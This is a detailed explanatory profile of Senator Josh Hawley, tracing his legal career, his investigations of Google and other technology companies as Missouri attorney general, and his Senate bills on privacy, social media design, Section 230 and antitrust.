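# Josh Hawley: from Missouri attorney general to Senate technology critic and AI legislator

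## Who is Josh Hawley, and what did he do before he held office?

Josh Hawley is an American lawyer and Republican politician who has represented Missouri in the US Senate since January 2019. He became nationally known for attacking Big Tech, his usual term for the largest American technology companies (chiefly Google, Facebook, Amazon, Apple and Twitter). Since 2023 he has been among the most active Republicans on artificial intelligence (AI) regulation. In a June 2026 keynote speech at a gala of American Compass, a conservative economic policy group, he called AI "the most powerful technology of our lifetimes" and a test of the country's "great moral covenant", according to his Senate office's *Hawley Keynotes American Compass New World Gala* (2026).

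Before he ran for anything, Hawley spent about a decade as a constitutional lawyer and law professor, and he wrote a book on Theodore Roosevelt and several long essays on liberty. His career in outline:

- 2002: history degree, Stanford University
- 2006: law degree, Yale Law School
- 2006–2008: law clerk, first to Judge Michael McConnell and then to Chief Justice John Roberts
- 2008–2011: appellate lawyer at Hogan & Hartson in Washington
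- 2011: associate professor at the University of Missouri School of Law; work for the Becket Fund for Religious Liberty until 2015
- January 2017 to January 2019: attorney general of Missouri
- January 2019 onward: US senator, with a second term won in 2024

### The offices and the laws

Missouri's attorney general is the state's chief lawyer and is elected every four years. The attorney general defends the state in court and enforces its consumer-protection law, the Missouri Merchandising Practices Act, against businesses that deceive or cheat their customers. Before suing, the office can send a company a civil investigative demand, a legally binding order to hand over documents or information. The attorney general can also settle cases and issue rules under the Act, but cannot pass laws.

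Senators can write bills, but both chambers of Congress have to pass a bill, and the president normally has to sign it, before it becomes law. A Senate subcommittee is a small group drawn from a larger committee and assigned part of its subject. The chair, the senior member from the majority party, calls the hearings, and the senior member from the minority party is the ranking member. A subcommittee can question executives in public and build a case for a bill, but it cannot pass one.

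Two areas of law come up throughout Hawley's career. Antitrust law restricts monopolies and forbids conduct or mergers that suppress competition. In a monopoly case, the government has to show that a company gained or kept its power by shutting out rivals, not just that it is large. Since the late 1970s, courts have mostly asked whether consumers ended up worse off, typically through higher prices. That test is hard to apply to services that are free to users. Section 230 is a 1996 law that generally protects online services from lawsuits over what their users post. Someone defamed in a Facebook post can sue the person who wrote it, but usually not Facebook. The law also protects services that remove posts in good faith.

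### Training and legal practice

Hawley studied history at Stanford under David Kennedy, a historian of the United States, and wrote his honors thesis on Roosevelt. He taught at a school in London for ten months, then went to Yale, where he was an editor of the *Yale Law Journal* and president of the student chapter of the Federalist Society, the country's main network of conservative and libertarian lawyers.

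Hawley's two clerkships, for McConnell and then Roberts, were the conventional route into elite appellate practice. McConnell, then a judge on the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit, was also a noted scholar of religious freedom. Roberts had been chief justice for two years when Hawley arrived. A Supreme Court clerk is a recent law graduate who works for one justice, normally for a year. Clerks read the thousands of petitions for the Court to hear cases, write memos on which ones it should accept, research the accepted cases and help draft opinions. The justices decide the cases, so a clerkship is better evidence of a clerk's ability and connections than of the clerk's own views.

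He went from the Court to Hogan & Hartson, Roberts's old firm, and then to the Becket Fund, a nonprofit law firm that takes religious-liberty cases. According to Becket's short biography, *Josh Hawley*, he worked there full time in Washington before moving to Missouri to teach. His courses at the university included constitutional law, legislation and torts (the law of civil wrongs).

Hawley's public résumé came to center on two Supreme Court victories from his years at Becket. *Hosanna-Tabor* (2012) began when a Lutheran school in Michigan dismissed a teacher whom the church also counted as a minister, and the federal employment commission sued on her behalf. Becket's lawyers found the case when the appeals court ruled against the school and offered to take it further, one of the lawyers who joined them recalls in *Hosanna-Tabor and the Ministerial Exception*. The justices held unanimously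 that employment-discrimination law does not apply to a church's choice of its ministers. In *Hobby Lobby* (2014), the family that owned a chain of craft stores objected on religious grounds to covering certain contraceptives in its employee health plan, as federal rules required. The Court sided with the family, 5 to 4, extending a religious-freedom statute to closely held for-profit companies.

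Hawley's role in the two cases became an issue when he ran for office. He helped write briefs and gave legal advice, but he did not argue either case before the justices. His 2016 campaign website described him as a lawyer who "has been to the Supreme Court and won", a line that The Missouri Times quoted in *Questions raised over Hawley's arguing of Hobby Lobby case*. The same report found nothing on the record for *Hobby Lobby* beyond his contributions to the briefs. Becket responded, in a statement quoted by PolitiFact, that he had served as co-counsel in both cases and that his work was critical at every stage. Hobby Lobby's general counsel credited him with "unique insight into the arguments" in a statement that Becket released to correct what it considered inaccuracies. Becket also said in that release that Hawley had played no part in a third case, *Holt v. Hobbs*. "Co-counsel" seems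 a fair description. The official biography from Hawley's Senate office goes further, calling him a "lead attorney" in both cases. That is hard to reconcile with the public filings, though filings don't reliably show who shaped an argument.

### The Roosevelt book

*'Bamboozled'*, a *Kansas City Star* profile (Lowry, Shorman and Adler, 2021), reports Kennedy's guess that Hawley's interest in Roosevelt came from a day or two of lectures on the 1912 presidential election. Kennedy taught the election as one of the few in American history fought over deep philosophical principles. Hawley turned the thesis into a book while he was at Yale. According to the profile, the book's title comes from the New Testament, which calls Noah "a preacher of righteousness."

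Hawley (2008), in *Theodore Roosevelt*, treats the president as a political thinker whose ideas set off twenty years of reform and permanently changed what Americans expected of their government. A reviewer in the Claremont Review of Books quotes several questions that Hawley credits Roosevelt with asking, including what democratic citizenship requires of people morally and intellectually, and how "the new industrial economy" could coexist with "republican equality and independence". The second question reflects an old worry. In the republican view, a man who owns his farm or shop depends on nobody for his living and can judge public questions freely. If he works for a railroad or a steel trust instead, that independence is in doubt, so in this view corporate size matters for self-government as well as for prices.

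Hawley was much less sure about Roosevelt's answers. He traced them to some unattractive sources, including social Darwinism and theories about the political superiority of the Teutonic "race", which the social gospel (a Protestant movement for social reform) only partly softened. He also contrasted Roosevelt with the American founders, who held that government rests on a compact and exists to protect natural rights. Roosevelt thought government had evolved through struggle, and he preferred to talk of duties. At one point Hawley called Roosevelt's vision "statist and coercive, perhaps even socialistic", yet he also insisted on calling Roosevelt a conservative. The Claremont reviewer admired the book's seriousness but complained that Hawley "can't quite figure out what he himself thinks about Progressivism".

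There were other complaints too. *Theodore Roosevelt* (Remillard, 2008), a blog post written before its author had read Hawley's book, called it an overstatement to credit one man with the spirit of the whole progressive era. Lembeck (2009), reviewing the book for the Theodore Roosevelt Association's journal, objected to its emphasis on race. The Claremont complaint matters most for Hawley's later career. In 2008 he had a question about big business and citizenship, and real doubts about the most famous attempt to answer it with federal power, but he had no program. He returned to Roosevelt, with fewer reservations, in his 2021 book *The Tyranny of Big Tech*.

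Kennedy wrote the foreword, and he later called Hawley "arguably the most gifted student I taught in 50 years" in an interview with *Politico Magazine* that The NewsTalkers reposted as *The Education of Josh Hawley*. By then he was also dismayed by Hawley, who had been the first senator to announce that he would object to certifying the 2020 election and had been photographed on January 6, 2021, raising a fist to demonstrators shortly before the attack on the Capitol. Kennedy told Lowry and colleagues that he was "more than a little bamboozled" and "certainly distressed". He had reread the book after the attack and thought Roosevelt would have been appalled. He did not think Hawley had incited the crowd, but he thought Hawley had lent credence to a falsehood about a rigged election. In *Josh Hawley is 'not going anywhere.' How did he get here?*, a *New York Times* profile based on more than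 50 interviews, Plott and Hakim also found Kennedy struggling to reconcile the student he had known with the senator. They saw broad consistency in Hawley's politics, and an attachment to steady advancement that his admirers had tended to miss.

### Liberty and its critics

In 2010, while in private practice, Hawley published "America's Epicurean Liberalism" in the journal *National Affairs*. He argued that Americans of both parties had come to understand liberty as self-development, meaning each person's right to define and pursue his own happiness, and that this creed could not explain what democratic life is for. He favored an ideal of self-government as the shared work of independent citizens. The essay returns to Roosevelt, presenting him as a president who wanted to use government to restore the independence of the yeoman, the small landowning farmer of Thomas Jefferson's ideal. It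 idealizes this history, since Jefferson's republic of small farmers was always partly an aspiration and was also a republic of slaveholding planters. The essay joins Hawley's economic worry to a moral one about individual autonomy, which came to dominate his academic writing.

Hawley (2014), in *The Intellectual Origins of (Modern) Substantive Due Process*, traced the legal history of the moral worry. The Constitution forbids states to take anyone's life, liberty or property without "due process of law". Under the doctrine of substantive due process, this clause protects certain liberties themselves, not just fair procedure. Judges relied on the doctrine in *Lochner v. New York* (1905) to strike down a limit on bakers' working hours, and in *Roe v. Wade* (1973) to recognize a right to abortion. Hawley thought critics of *Roe* misunderstood the connection between the two cases when they said,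 as they often do, that *Roe* repeated *Lochner*.

Hawley argues that *Roe* took its idea of liberty from *Lochner*'s opponents. In his account, the *Lochner* judges were protecting a private sphere rather than a list of individual rights, and government could enter that sphere only with regulations reasonably necessary to public health, safety or morals. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes and the progressives attacked the premises of that view, including natural rights, and had won by the late 1930s. The Court dropped the old doctrine but kept the idea that the due process clause protects "liberty" in general, without settling what the word now meant. Liberal thinkers such as John Dewey and Isaiah Berlin gave it a new meaning by combining skepticism about permanent moral truths with an older ideal of being true to oneself. From the 1960s the justices read that meaning into the Constitution, starting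 with cases on contraception.

David Bernstein, a law professor who has defended *Lochner*'s reputation and whom Hawley had accused of misreading the case, wrote a reply. Bernstein (2017) accepted that Holmes had rejected the natural-rights premise of the old decisions. In the abstract, reprinted by the Legal History Blog (2017), he objected generally to tidy stories about the past that deliver a lesson for the present, saying that the history is "complicated". That is a reasonable worry about any account in which one idea replaces another so cleanly.

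Hawley's conclusion was more guarded than his later speeches would suggest. He left open whether the modern idea of liberty is worthwhile or legitimate as constitutional interpretation, calling these "entirely different questions". He rejected the historical pedigree that modern supporters claim for *Lochner*, but wrote only that the doctrine "may or may not be worthy of revival". Reviving it would make it harder for governments to regulate business.

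A year later, in *Return to Political Theology*, Hawley (2015) used the English theologian N.T. Wright's study of the Apostle Paul to attack what the political theorist Mark Lilla calls the Great Separation, the claim that limited government is possible only if religion stays out of politics. Hawley replied that this arrangement is not neutral. He wrote in the introduction that it derives sovereignty from individual autonomy and places it in the state, which then ranks above every other association and may direct them all. Paul's alternative, on this reading, is a government whose authority is temporary and therefore limited, because Christ is the real sovereign. Hawley said explicitly that this alternative involves neither rule by priests nor compelled belief.

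In this article, the state is the overbearing power and associations such as churches are at risk, as they are in *Hosanna-Tabor* from Becket's perspective. The two law review articles are about judges and theologians, not corporations. *Hobby Lobby*, if anything, put him on a company's side against a federal regulation. A reader in 2015 could have predicted that Hawley would distrust any philosophy built on individual choice, but it was much harder to foresee that he would direct that distrust at Silicon Valley.

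### The 2016 election

Hawley announced his campaign for attorney general in July 2015 and took time off from teaching to run. The Pathway (2015), the newspaper of Missouri's Southern Baptists, reported that he had spoken in many of their churches, and it presented the two Supreme Court cases as his main credential. Hawley wanted a "federalism unit" in the attorney general's office to press Missouri's interests in federal courts, before federal regulators and in testimony to Congress, according to WORLD's *Missouri AG contender has deep religious liberty legal roots*.

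Hawley raised $9.2 million for his 2016 campaign for Missouri attorney general, including $4.4 million from David Humphreys, the chief executive of a building-products company in Joplin. He beat Kurt Schaefer in the August Republican primary with 64% of the vote and the Democrat, Teresa Hensley, in November with 58.5%. He was the first Republican to win the office since 1988.

People remember Hawley's campaign for attorney general mostly for a television advertisement in which he promised that he was not a career politician using one office to reach the next, while men in suits climbed ladders behind him. He began his Senate campaign less than a year after taking office. Members of both parties brought up the advertisement, and Lowry and colleagues later obtained emails that made the promise look worse. Within months of his swearing-in, prominent Republicans, including former senator John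 Danforth, were publicly urging a supposedly reluctant Hawley to run, and his team was in close contact with them throughout.

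## What did he do about technology companies as Missouri attorney general?

Hawley took office on January 9, 2017. Over the next two years he investigated Google, Facebook, Uber, the credit bureau Equifax and Backpage, a classified-advertising website. The Google investigation made him known as a critic of Big Tech, but it was unfinished when he left for the Senate. Only two less famous cases, both about data breaches, brought in money.

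### The consumer-law method

In June 2017, Hawley used the Merchandising Practices Act, which covers very different industries, against drug makers. Missouri became the third state to sue over the marketing of opioid painkillers, according to Insurance Journal's *Missouri Becomes 3rd State to Sue Opioid Manufacturers* (2017). Hawley accused Purdue Pharma, Johnson & Johnson and units of Endo of using front organizations and fake research to hide how addictive their products were. He had a similar theory about technology companies, that they might be misleading people about what they did with personal data.

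An attorney general can issue a civil investigative demand as soon as it "appears" that someone has broken the law. The company then has at most twenty days to ask a state court to narrow the demand or set it aside. If the company refuses to comply, the attorney general has to seek a court order enforcing the demand, and defying that order is contempt. Concealing, withholding or destroying documents to evade a demand is a misdemeanor.

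In May 2017, Hawley demanded Backpage's records on how it screened and edited advertisements, after a US Senate subcommittee had reported that the site facilitated and concealed sex trafficking. In June he went to state court to enforce the demand. He said Missouri was the only state pursuing the site under consumer-protection law, according to KBIA's *Missouri AG Hawley looking for state court's help* (2017). Backpage objected and produced no documents, and in July it sued him in federal court, arguing that Section 230 barred the whole investigation.

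Hawley replied that Section 230 protects a website only from liability for what other people create. He alleged that Backpage's employees had solicited illegal advertisements, helped write them, and revised suspicious ones to avoid police attention. If that was true, Backpage was partly the author of those advertisements. Earlier plaintiffs had lost because they challenged the site's posting rules, which a federal appeals court treated as a publisher's ordinary editorial choices.

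On November 28, 2017, Magistrate Judge Patricia Cohen dismissed Backpage's suit against Hawley (*Backpage.com, LLC v. Hawley*). She did not decide whether Section 230 protected Backpage, writing that the question depended on disputed facts and that the company could raise the defense in the state case Hawley had already started. His early filing mattered to the outcome. Cohen cited a case in which federal judges could hear Google's challenge to a Mississippi subpoena because the attorney general there had never gone to state court to enforce it.

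So Hawley won only the right to keep investigating. Brown (2017), in *Missouri Attorney General Hawley Files Desperate and Deceptive Motion*, objected that his supposedly new evidence concerned foreign contractors working on foreign websites. In August 2017, Hawley had also joined 49 other attorneys general in asking Congress to amend the law containing Section 230 so that it would not block state criminal laws against online trafficking. Two years later, he introduced his own Senate bill to change Section 230.

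### The Google investigation

On November 13, 2017, Hawley announced at a press conference that his office had issued a civil investigative demand to Google. He broadcast the press conference on Facebook, and *Google Is Being Investigated By Missouri Attorney General* (Vanian, 2017) pointed out that he did not use Google's YouTube. Hawley said compliance was "not optional", according to The Missouri Times, but he acknowledged that Google could contest the demand. The company had until January 22, 2018, to respond.

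The press release, reposted as the Missouri Attorney General's Office's *Missouri attorney general announces investigation of Google* (2017), named two bodies of law, the Merchandising Practices Act and Missouri's antitrust laws. It also listed three subjects:

- Google's collection, use and disclosure of information about its users
- its alleged taking of content from competitors' websites
- its alleged manipulation of search results to favor its own sites and demote rivals

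The first subject was mainly a consumer-law question about whether Google's conduct matched its privacy policy. According to *Missouri AG Announces Investigation Into Tech Company's Privacy Policies* (2017), a summary by the law firm Orrick, the office wanted documents on how Google tracked people online, which outside companies received their data, and what it disclosed about collecting records of card purchases. Hawley said his office's work suggested that Google might be collecting much more than it told people, without giving them a meaningful way to opt out.

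The other two subjects were closer to antitrust. That September, Yelp, which publishes reviews of local businesses, had complained to federal regulators and all 50 states that Google was reusing Yelp's images in local search results. Hawley argued that such copying, known as scraping, could drive competitors out of the market and so deprive consumers of useful services. On search results, he said people expect the top result to be the most relevant, and that Google might be using its "near-monopoly power" to put its own sites there instead. He said "substantial evidence" supported this but, as Vanian noted, cited none.

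At the same press conference, he asked how algorithms influence which news articles people see. That question doesn't fit neatly under either body of law, because it concerns power over public opinion more than fraud or lost competition.

Google's spokesman, Patrick Lenihan, said the company had not yet received the subpoena. He added that it had "strong privacy protections" and operated in a "highly competitive and dynamic environment".

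Regulators had already disagreed about Google's search results. In June 2017 the European Union had fined the company $2.7 billion for unfairly promoting its own shopping service. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US antitrust and consumer law, had closed an investigation in 2013. It had found insufficient evidence that Google manipulated its algorithms to hurt competing specialist sites, according to the ABA Journal's *Missouri AG subpoenas Google to investigate antitrust and consumer protection violations*. Hawley called that outcome a "free pass". His office argued that the FTC's inaction had left room for a state lawsuit, the Southeast Missourian reported. Missouri could still sue, but it would have had to prove conduct for which federal investigators had found insufficient evidence.

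Hawley widened the inquiry on July 25, 2018, a week after the European Commission fined Google $5.1 billion over Android, its operating system for phones. The Commission had found that Google required phone manufacturers to pre-install its search app and browser to get access to many Android apps. Hawley's second subpoena concerned similar conduct. In a statement quoted in Legal Newsline's *Missouri attorney general alleges Google paid manufacturers to have web browser pre-installed*, he argued that shutting out rivals also harmed privacy, because some of them might have protected personal data better. Under this argument, Google's conduct could harm consumers even if it didn't raise prices.

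### Facebook, Uber and Equifax

Hawley began investigating Facebook on April 2, 2018, after reports that Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm that had worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, had obtained data on about 50 million Facebook users. This time he relied on consumer law alone. The Missouri Times reported that his demand contained about 60 questions and set a deadline of May 29. Hawley wanted to know whether Facebook told users what data it collected, how it used the data and who received it.

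Hawley's office asked Facebook what it had given Cambridge Analytica, how many Missourians this affected, and whether it had collected call and text histories from Android phones, the Associated Press reported (Ballentine, 2018). The office also asked which political campaigns had received user data, singling out Barack Obama's 2012 campaign. That was a legitimate question about Facebook's practices, but it was also convenient for a Republican candidate because the scandal involved a Republican campaign's consultants. Facebook said it looked forward to responding. The public record shows no lawsuit or settlement from this inquiry during Hawley's term.

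Uber learned in November 2016 that hackers had obtained the license information of about 600,000 drivers, but it did not report the breach for a year. Hawley wrote to its chief executive demanding that the company notify the people affected. In 2018 Uber agreed to pay the states $148 million and improve its data security. Missouri received over $2.2 million, and The Missouri Times reported that each affected driver in the state would get $100.

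Hawley had also joined other states in investigating Equifax after a 2017 breach exposed the personal information of about 143 million Americans. The case settled under his successor, Eric Schmitt, for up to $425 million in consumer restitution and $175 million for the states, of which Missouri got over $2.3 million. Both settlements involved many states, so Hawley's own contribution is hard to judge.

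### What the Google inquiry produced

In April 2018 Hawley's office was still gathering information from Google, and he left in January 2019 without having sued the company. He later blamed Google for the slow progress. According to BNN Bloomberg, he said the company first claimed that Missouri's consumer law did not apply to it because it sold consumers nothing, and then delayed handing over documents. This is only Hawley's account, but the legal argument he attributed to Google is plausible, because the Act concerns the sale and advertisement of merchandise and may not cover a free search engine.

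The investigation continued after Hawley left office. In September 2019 Schmitt joined a Texas-led coalition of 50 attorneys general investigating Google, and Missouri's existing inquiry became part of it, The Missouri Times reported. On October 20, 2020, Missouri, ten other states and the US Justice Department sued Google for unlawfully maintaining monopolies in search and search advertising.

*Missouri Attorney General Joins Department of Justice Lawsuit Against Google* (Schmitt, 2020) describes that case as centered on agreements that made Google the default search engine on phones and browsers. The case was therefore closer to Hawley's second subpoena than to the three subjects he announced in 2017. The plaintiffs also argued that weaker competition had reduced the quality of search, including its privacy. This overlap does not show that Missouri's files shaped the federal case, because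 the European Commission had already made the Android allegations public.

### Was he the first?

Hawley has claimed to be first in several ways. In August 2018 he said he was the "only" attorney general in the country fighting to hold the big technology companies accountable. In 2019 he told The Missouri Times that he had launched the "first antitrust and privacy investigation of Big Tech by an attorney general". *Sens. Hawley, Blumenthal Write to DOJ* (2020), a press release from the Office of Senator Josh Hawley, describes him as the first attorney general to open an antitrust investigation into Google.

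In 2018, Hawley claimed to be the only state attorney general going after tech giants. PolitiFact rated the claim Mostly False (Jacobson, 2018, *Is Josh Hawley the only state AG going after tech giants?*). Mississippi's attorney general, Jim Hood, had subpoenaed Google in 2015 over its search practices. Hood then sued the company on January 17, 2017, eight days after Hawley took office, over its handling of data from public school students. Washington State had also sued both Google and Facebook in June 2018 over records of political advertising. Hawley's campaign replied that he had meant civil investigative demands, but Texas had served one on Equifax in November 2017.

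The 2020 version is also questionable, because the Associated Press (2017) noted on the day Hawley announced his inquiry that earlier state investigations of Google for alleged abuses of its power had reached no definitive conclusions. The 2019 wording, which combines antitrust with privacy, is the easiest to defend. Jacobson found that Hawley's inquiries were potentially broader than the other states' lawsuits, and one consultant he interviewed ranked Hawley among the leaders in investigating the industry. The same consultant pointed out that states don't always publish these demands, so nobody can be sure who was first.

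### The Senate race and the dispute over motive

Hawley declared his candidacy for the Senate in October 2017, about a month before he announced the Google investigation. When a reporter asked whether the campaign had influenced his decision to investigate, he said the goal was to "protect the people of Missouri". He gave a similar denial about Facebook the following April.

Democrats also pointed out that Peter Thiel, a PayPal co-founder and critic of Google, had given $300,000 to Hawley's campaign for attorney general. The state party said Hawley had accepted another $5,400 from Thiel days before the Google announcement. Hawley called the criticism "just nonsense", according to Ballentine.

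The investigation helped him as a candidate, and his Senate campaign used it to raise money. He had used consumer law against companies earlier, with Backpage and the opioid makers, but that is weak evidence of conviction because prominent Republicans were already urging him to run by then. Better evidence is that he kept pursuing the same companies after he won. He probably believed in the case and also knew it would help him politically.

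On November 6, 2018, Hawley defeated Claire McCaskill, the two-term Democratic incumbent, by 51.4% to 45.6%, a margin of about 142,000 votes. The campaign centered more on health insurance than on technology.

Shortly before the vote, *The Kansas City Star* reported that political consultants who later ran Hawley's Senate campaign had been directing his official staff. Hawley called the story absurdly false and said that "nobody ran that office but me". Missouri's Republican secretary of state, Jay Ashcroft, investigated whether Hawley had used public resources to help his campaign. Ashcroft closed the case in February 2019, saying he lacked "reasonable trustworthy information that an offense has been committed" (St. Louis Public Radio, 2019). He reasoned that elected officials often develop priorities that also raise their public profile.

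The office lost a separate case about public records. In late 2017 the Democratic Senatorial Campaign Committee, the party's national organization for Senate races, requested the staff's correspondence with the consultants. The official in charge of records replied that there was none. But the messages were in private email accounts, including his own, according to St. Louis Public Radio's *Under Josh Hawley, Missouri Attorney General's office broke transparency laws on purpose* (2022).

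On November 14, 2022, Judge Jon Beetem ruled that the attorney general's office had "knowingly and purposefully" violated the state's open-records law, which it is supposed to enforce. He concluded that the staff had withheld the messages because releasing them could have hurt Hawley's campaign. He imposed the maximum penalty of $12,000 and later added $242,385 in legal fees, which the state had to pay, as KCUR's *Missouri must pay $240,000 for public record violations* (2023) reported. Hawley's spokesman called the lawsuit a "witch hunt" and said the office had eventually released the records voluntarily.

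Beetem ruled against the office, not Hawley personally, and the ruling does not show that the consultants were involved in the technology investigations. It is still an awkward part of Hawley's record, because his staff denied having these messages at about the time he was demanding that Google be open about its practices.

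## What is his case against Big Tech, and what did he propose?

In the Senate, Hawley turned from investigating technology companies to writing bills about them. Between 2019 and 2022 he sponsored or cosponsored about a dozen bills on privacy, addictive design, China, Section 230 and monopoly. Of those described below, only a ban on TikTok on federal government devices became law in any form. None of the others passed either chamber. Hawley explained the thinking behind his bills in a 2021 book, *The Tyranny of Big Tech*.

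### Privacy

In May 2019, Hawley introduced the Do Not Track Act, modeled on the national Do Not Call list for telemarketing. A user would change one browser setting or download an app, and online companies could then collect only the data "indispensable" to their services. Companies could not build a profile of that user, pass the data to most other companies or discriminate against people who opted out. Violators would face fines of up to $1,000 a day for each person affected, the Associated Press (2019) reported. An earlier, voluntary version had failed because large companies refused to comply, according to *Senator Hawley to Introduce Legislation to Give the American People* (2019), from Hawley's office.

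Two Democrats, Dianne Feinstein of California and Mark Warner of Virginia, cosponsored the bill. ProPublica's *S.1578* (2019) lists no action on it after May 21, the day the Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee.

Hawley also tried to get the same result without legislation. In June 2019 he asked Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, to make app developers certify that they would respect the "Limit Ad Tracking" setting on Apple's phones. In the letter, which his office published as *Senator Hawley Asks Tim Cook to Provide Apple Customers* (2019), he argued that a developer that promised this and collected the data anyway would be breaking existing laws against deceptive trade practices, the same consumer-law theory he had used in Missouri. In 2021 Apple began requiring apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites, but there is no evidence that Hawley's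 letter was the reason.

He worked with Democrats on two other privacy bills that year. With Ed Markey of Massachusetts, he proposed extending the federal children's privacy law to users aged 13 to 15, who would have to consent before a company collected their personal or location data. His bill with Warner, the DASHBOARD Act, applied to services with more than 100 million monthly users. According to the News/Media Alliance, a publishers' trade group, it would have required those services to disclose what data they collected and what it was worth, and to let users delete it.

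### Addictive design

Hawley's *Social Media Addiction Reduction Technology Act* (2019), or SMART Act, shows how far he was willing to go in regulating a product's design. Three months after it became law, social media companies would have had to stop using four features:

- infinite scroll, which loads more posts when a user nears the end of a page
- feeds that load more than a typical user scrolls through in three minutes, unless the user asks for more
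- autoplay of music and videos, with exceptions for music services, playlists and advertisements
- badges and other rewards for using the platform, unless they gave substantially more access to its services or functions

Three months later, companies would also have had to limit each user to 30 minutes a day by default. Time would count across devices and across services with the same owner. Facebook owned Instagram, so someone who spent 20 minutes on Instagram on a phone and 10 minutes on Facebook on a laptop would reach the limit. Users could raise or remove the limit, but it would return to 30 minutes on the first day of each month. A pop-up would also show users their total time for the day at least once every 30 minutes.

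The bill covered more than the largest companies, since its definition of a social media platform had no minimum size and included dating services. A separate rule would have required every website and app to make "decline" as easy to choose as "accept" and to put "decline" first. The FTC and the Department of Health and Human Services could have jointly banned similar practices, but their rules would have expired after three years unless Congress wrote them into law. State attorneys general could have sued violators.

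Hawley argued that these designs interfere with free choice. The end of a page gives readers a moment to decide whether to continue, and infinite scroll removes that moment. His office's *Sen. Hawley Introduces Legislation to Curb Social Media Addiction* (2019) cited a 56% rise in average daily use since 2012, to 2 hours and 8 minutes. That rise could reflect either compulsion or enjoyment. The libertarian magazine Reason ridiculed him for devoting a senator's attention to YouTube's autoplay. Hawley could reply that users would remain free to watch as much as they wanted, though the bill would have removed features that some of them prefer. The bill had no cosponsors and died in committee, according to LegiScan's *SMART Act* (2019).

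In May 2019, Hawley and two Democrats, Markey and Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, proposed a narrower bill on video games. It would have banned loot boxes and "pay-to-win" purchases in games aimed at minors. Loot boxes are paid-for prizes whose contents the player learns only after buying, and pay-to-win purchases give paying players a competitive advantage. The ban would also have applied to games for a wider audience if their makers knowingly let minors make such purchases.

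### China

In November 2019 Hawley introduced the National Security and Personal Data Protection Act, which would have barred American companies from storing Americans' data in China. Chinese-owned services such as TikTok could have collected only the data they needed to operate and could not have sent it to China. He argued that the Chinese government could compel companies within its reach to hand over data.

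In March 2020, Hawley and Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, introduced a much narrower bill to remove TikTok from federal government devices. The Senate passed it unanimously that August, but the House did not take it up. Hawley reintroduced it in 2021, the Senate passed it again in December 2022, and Congress included it in a spending law that President Biden signed on December 29. The law directed the White House budget office to set standards for removing the app from executive agencies' devices, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. It did not restrict TikTok's business with private users, which probably explains why it passed when bills aimed at companies' revenue did not.

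### Section 230

Hawley had argued against Backpage that Section 230 did not protect a website that helped write illegal advertisements. As a senator, he proposed making the protection conditional on how companies behaved more generally.

His first attempt, the Ending Support for Internet Censorship Act of June 2019, covered companies with more than 30 million monthly users in the United States, 300 million worldwide or $500 million in annual revenue. To keep their immunity, they would have had to prove to the FTC every two years that their moderation was politically neutral. The bill had no cosponsors. Its central weakness is that federal officials would have judged the political balance of private editorial decisions. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned state laws, the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about what to show in its main feeds as protected speech and rejected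 the goal of correcting the feeds' political balance.

Hawley then proposed enforcement through courts instead of regulators. His June 2020 bill with Marco Rubio and other Republicans would have required large platforms to promise to apply their own rules in good faith, and let users sue for $5,000 plus legal fees if a platform broke that promise. A month later, he proposed removing Section 230 immunity from large platforms that showed behavioral ads, which are chosen using data about a person's activities. Neither bill required anyone to define political neutrality. He returned to Section 230 in 2023 with a bill about AI.

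### Monopoly

Hawley met Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, in September 2019 and asked him to sell Instagram and WhatsApp and to accept an outside audit for political bias. Hawley wrote on Twitter that Zuckerberg refused both, as quoted in Reason's *Josh Hawley Says Libertarians Who Defend Tech Are Enamored with Power*.

A month later, Hawley joined Warner and Blumenthal on a bill meant to make leaving a platform easier. It would have required services with more than 100 million monthly American users to let people take their data elsewhere and communicate with users of rival services.

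By April 2021 he wanted to go much further, and he introduced two bills within about a week. One, the Trust-Busting for the Twenty-First Century Act, would have banned all mergers and acquisitions by companies worth more than $100 billion, in any industry. Courts would have asked whether conduct harmed competition, rather than mainly whether it harmed consumers, and companies that lost federal antitrust cases would have forfeited the profits from their illegal conduct. The bill also would have stopped dominant digital companies from favoring their own search results without telling users, which was one of his complaints about Google in Missouri.

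The Bust Up Big Tech Act would have barred dominant companies from running a search engine or marketplace while selling their own competing products there. Amazon, for instance, could have run its marketplace or sold its own products on it, but not both. The bill would also have forced such companies to stop providing web hosting to others. In January 2021, Amazon had stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with conservatives.

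Hawley had no Democratic partner on either bill. But later that year he cosponsored a bill led by Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, to stop large platforms from favoring their own products. The Judiciary Committee approved it in January 2022, but it never reached a floor vote.

### January 6 and the book's publication

Simon & Schuster announced *The Tyranny of Big Tech* in October 2020. On December 30, Hawley said he would object when Congress counted the electoral votes from that year's presidential election. Under the law at the time, one senator and one representative could together force both chambers to debate and vote on a state's result.

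He gave two reasons, saying that Pennsylvania had not followed its own election laws and that Facebook and Twitter had interfered in the election to help Joe Biden. Pennsylvania's highest court had already dismissed a challenge to the state's mail-voting law because the plaintiffs had waited until after the election, and it upheld the law in 2022. The second reason came from his campaign against Big Tech. Twitter and Facebook had restricted a news story about Biden's son Hunter weeks before the vote. People can reasonably think that was wrong, but it did not affect whether Pennsylvania had lawfully appointed its electors.

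After the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021, Hawley still voted for the objections to Arizona's and Pennsylvania's electoral votes. The Senate rejected them 93–6 and 92–7. Hawley condemned the violence and defended his objection as representing his constituents.

Simon & Schuster cancelled the book the next day, saying it could not support Hawley after his role in "a dangerous threat to our democracy and freedom." Hawley called the decision "Orwellian" and a violation of the First Amendment, but that amendment restrains the government, not publishers. On January 18 Regnery, a conservative publisher whose books Simon & Schuster distributed, took over the book and published it on May 4. The Claremont Review of Books reported that Amazon made the book difficult to buy for a time, but Townhall's *Josh Hawley's Latest Book Uses Our Founding to Warn of Big Tech* (2021) reported that it ranked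 19th among all books on Amazon within days of its release.

### The argument of *The Tyranny of Big Tech*

Hawley begins with the industrial monopolies of the late nineteenth century. He argues that large corporations threatened the economic independence on which the founders' republican tradition of self-government rested. He presents Theodore Roosevelt, who took the railroad and oil monopolies to court as president, as the last great defender of that tradition. Hawley had treated Roosevelt's ideas with more suspicion in his 2008 biography of him.

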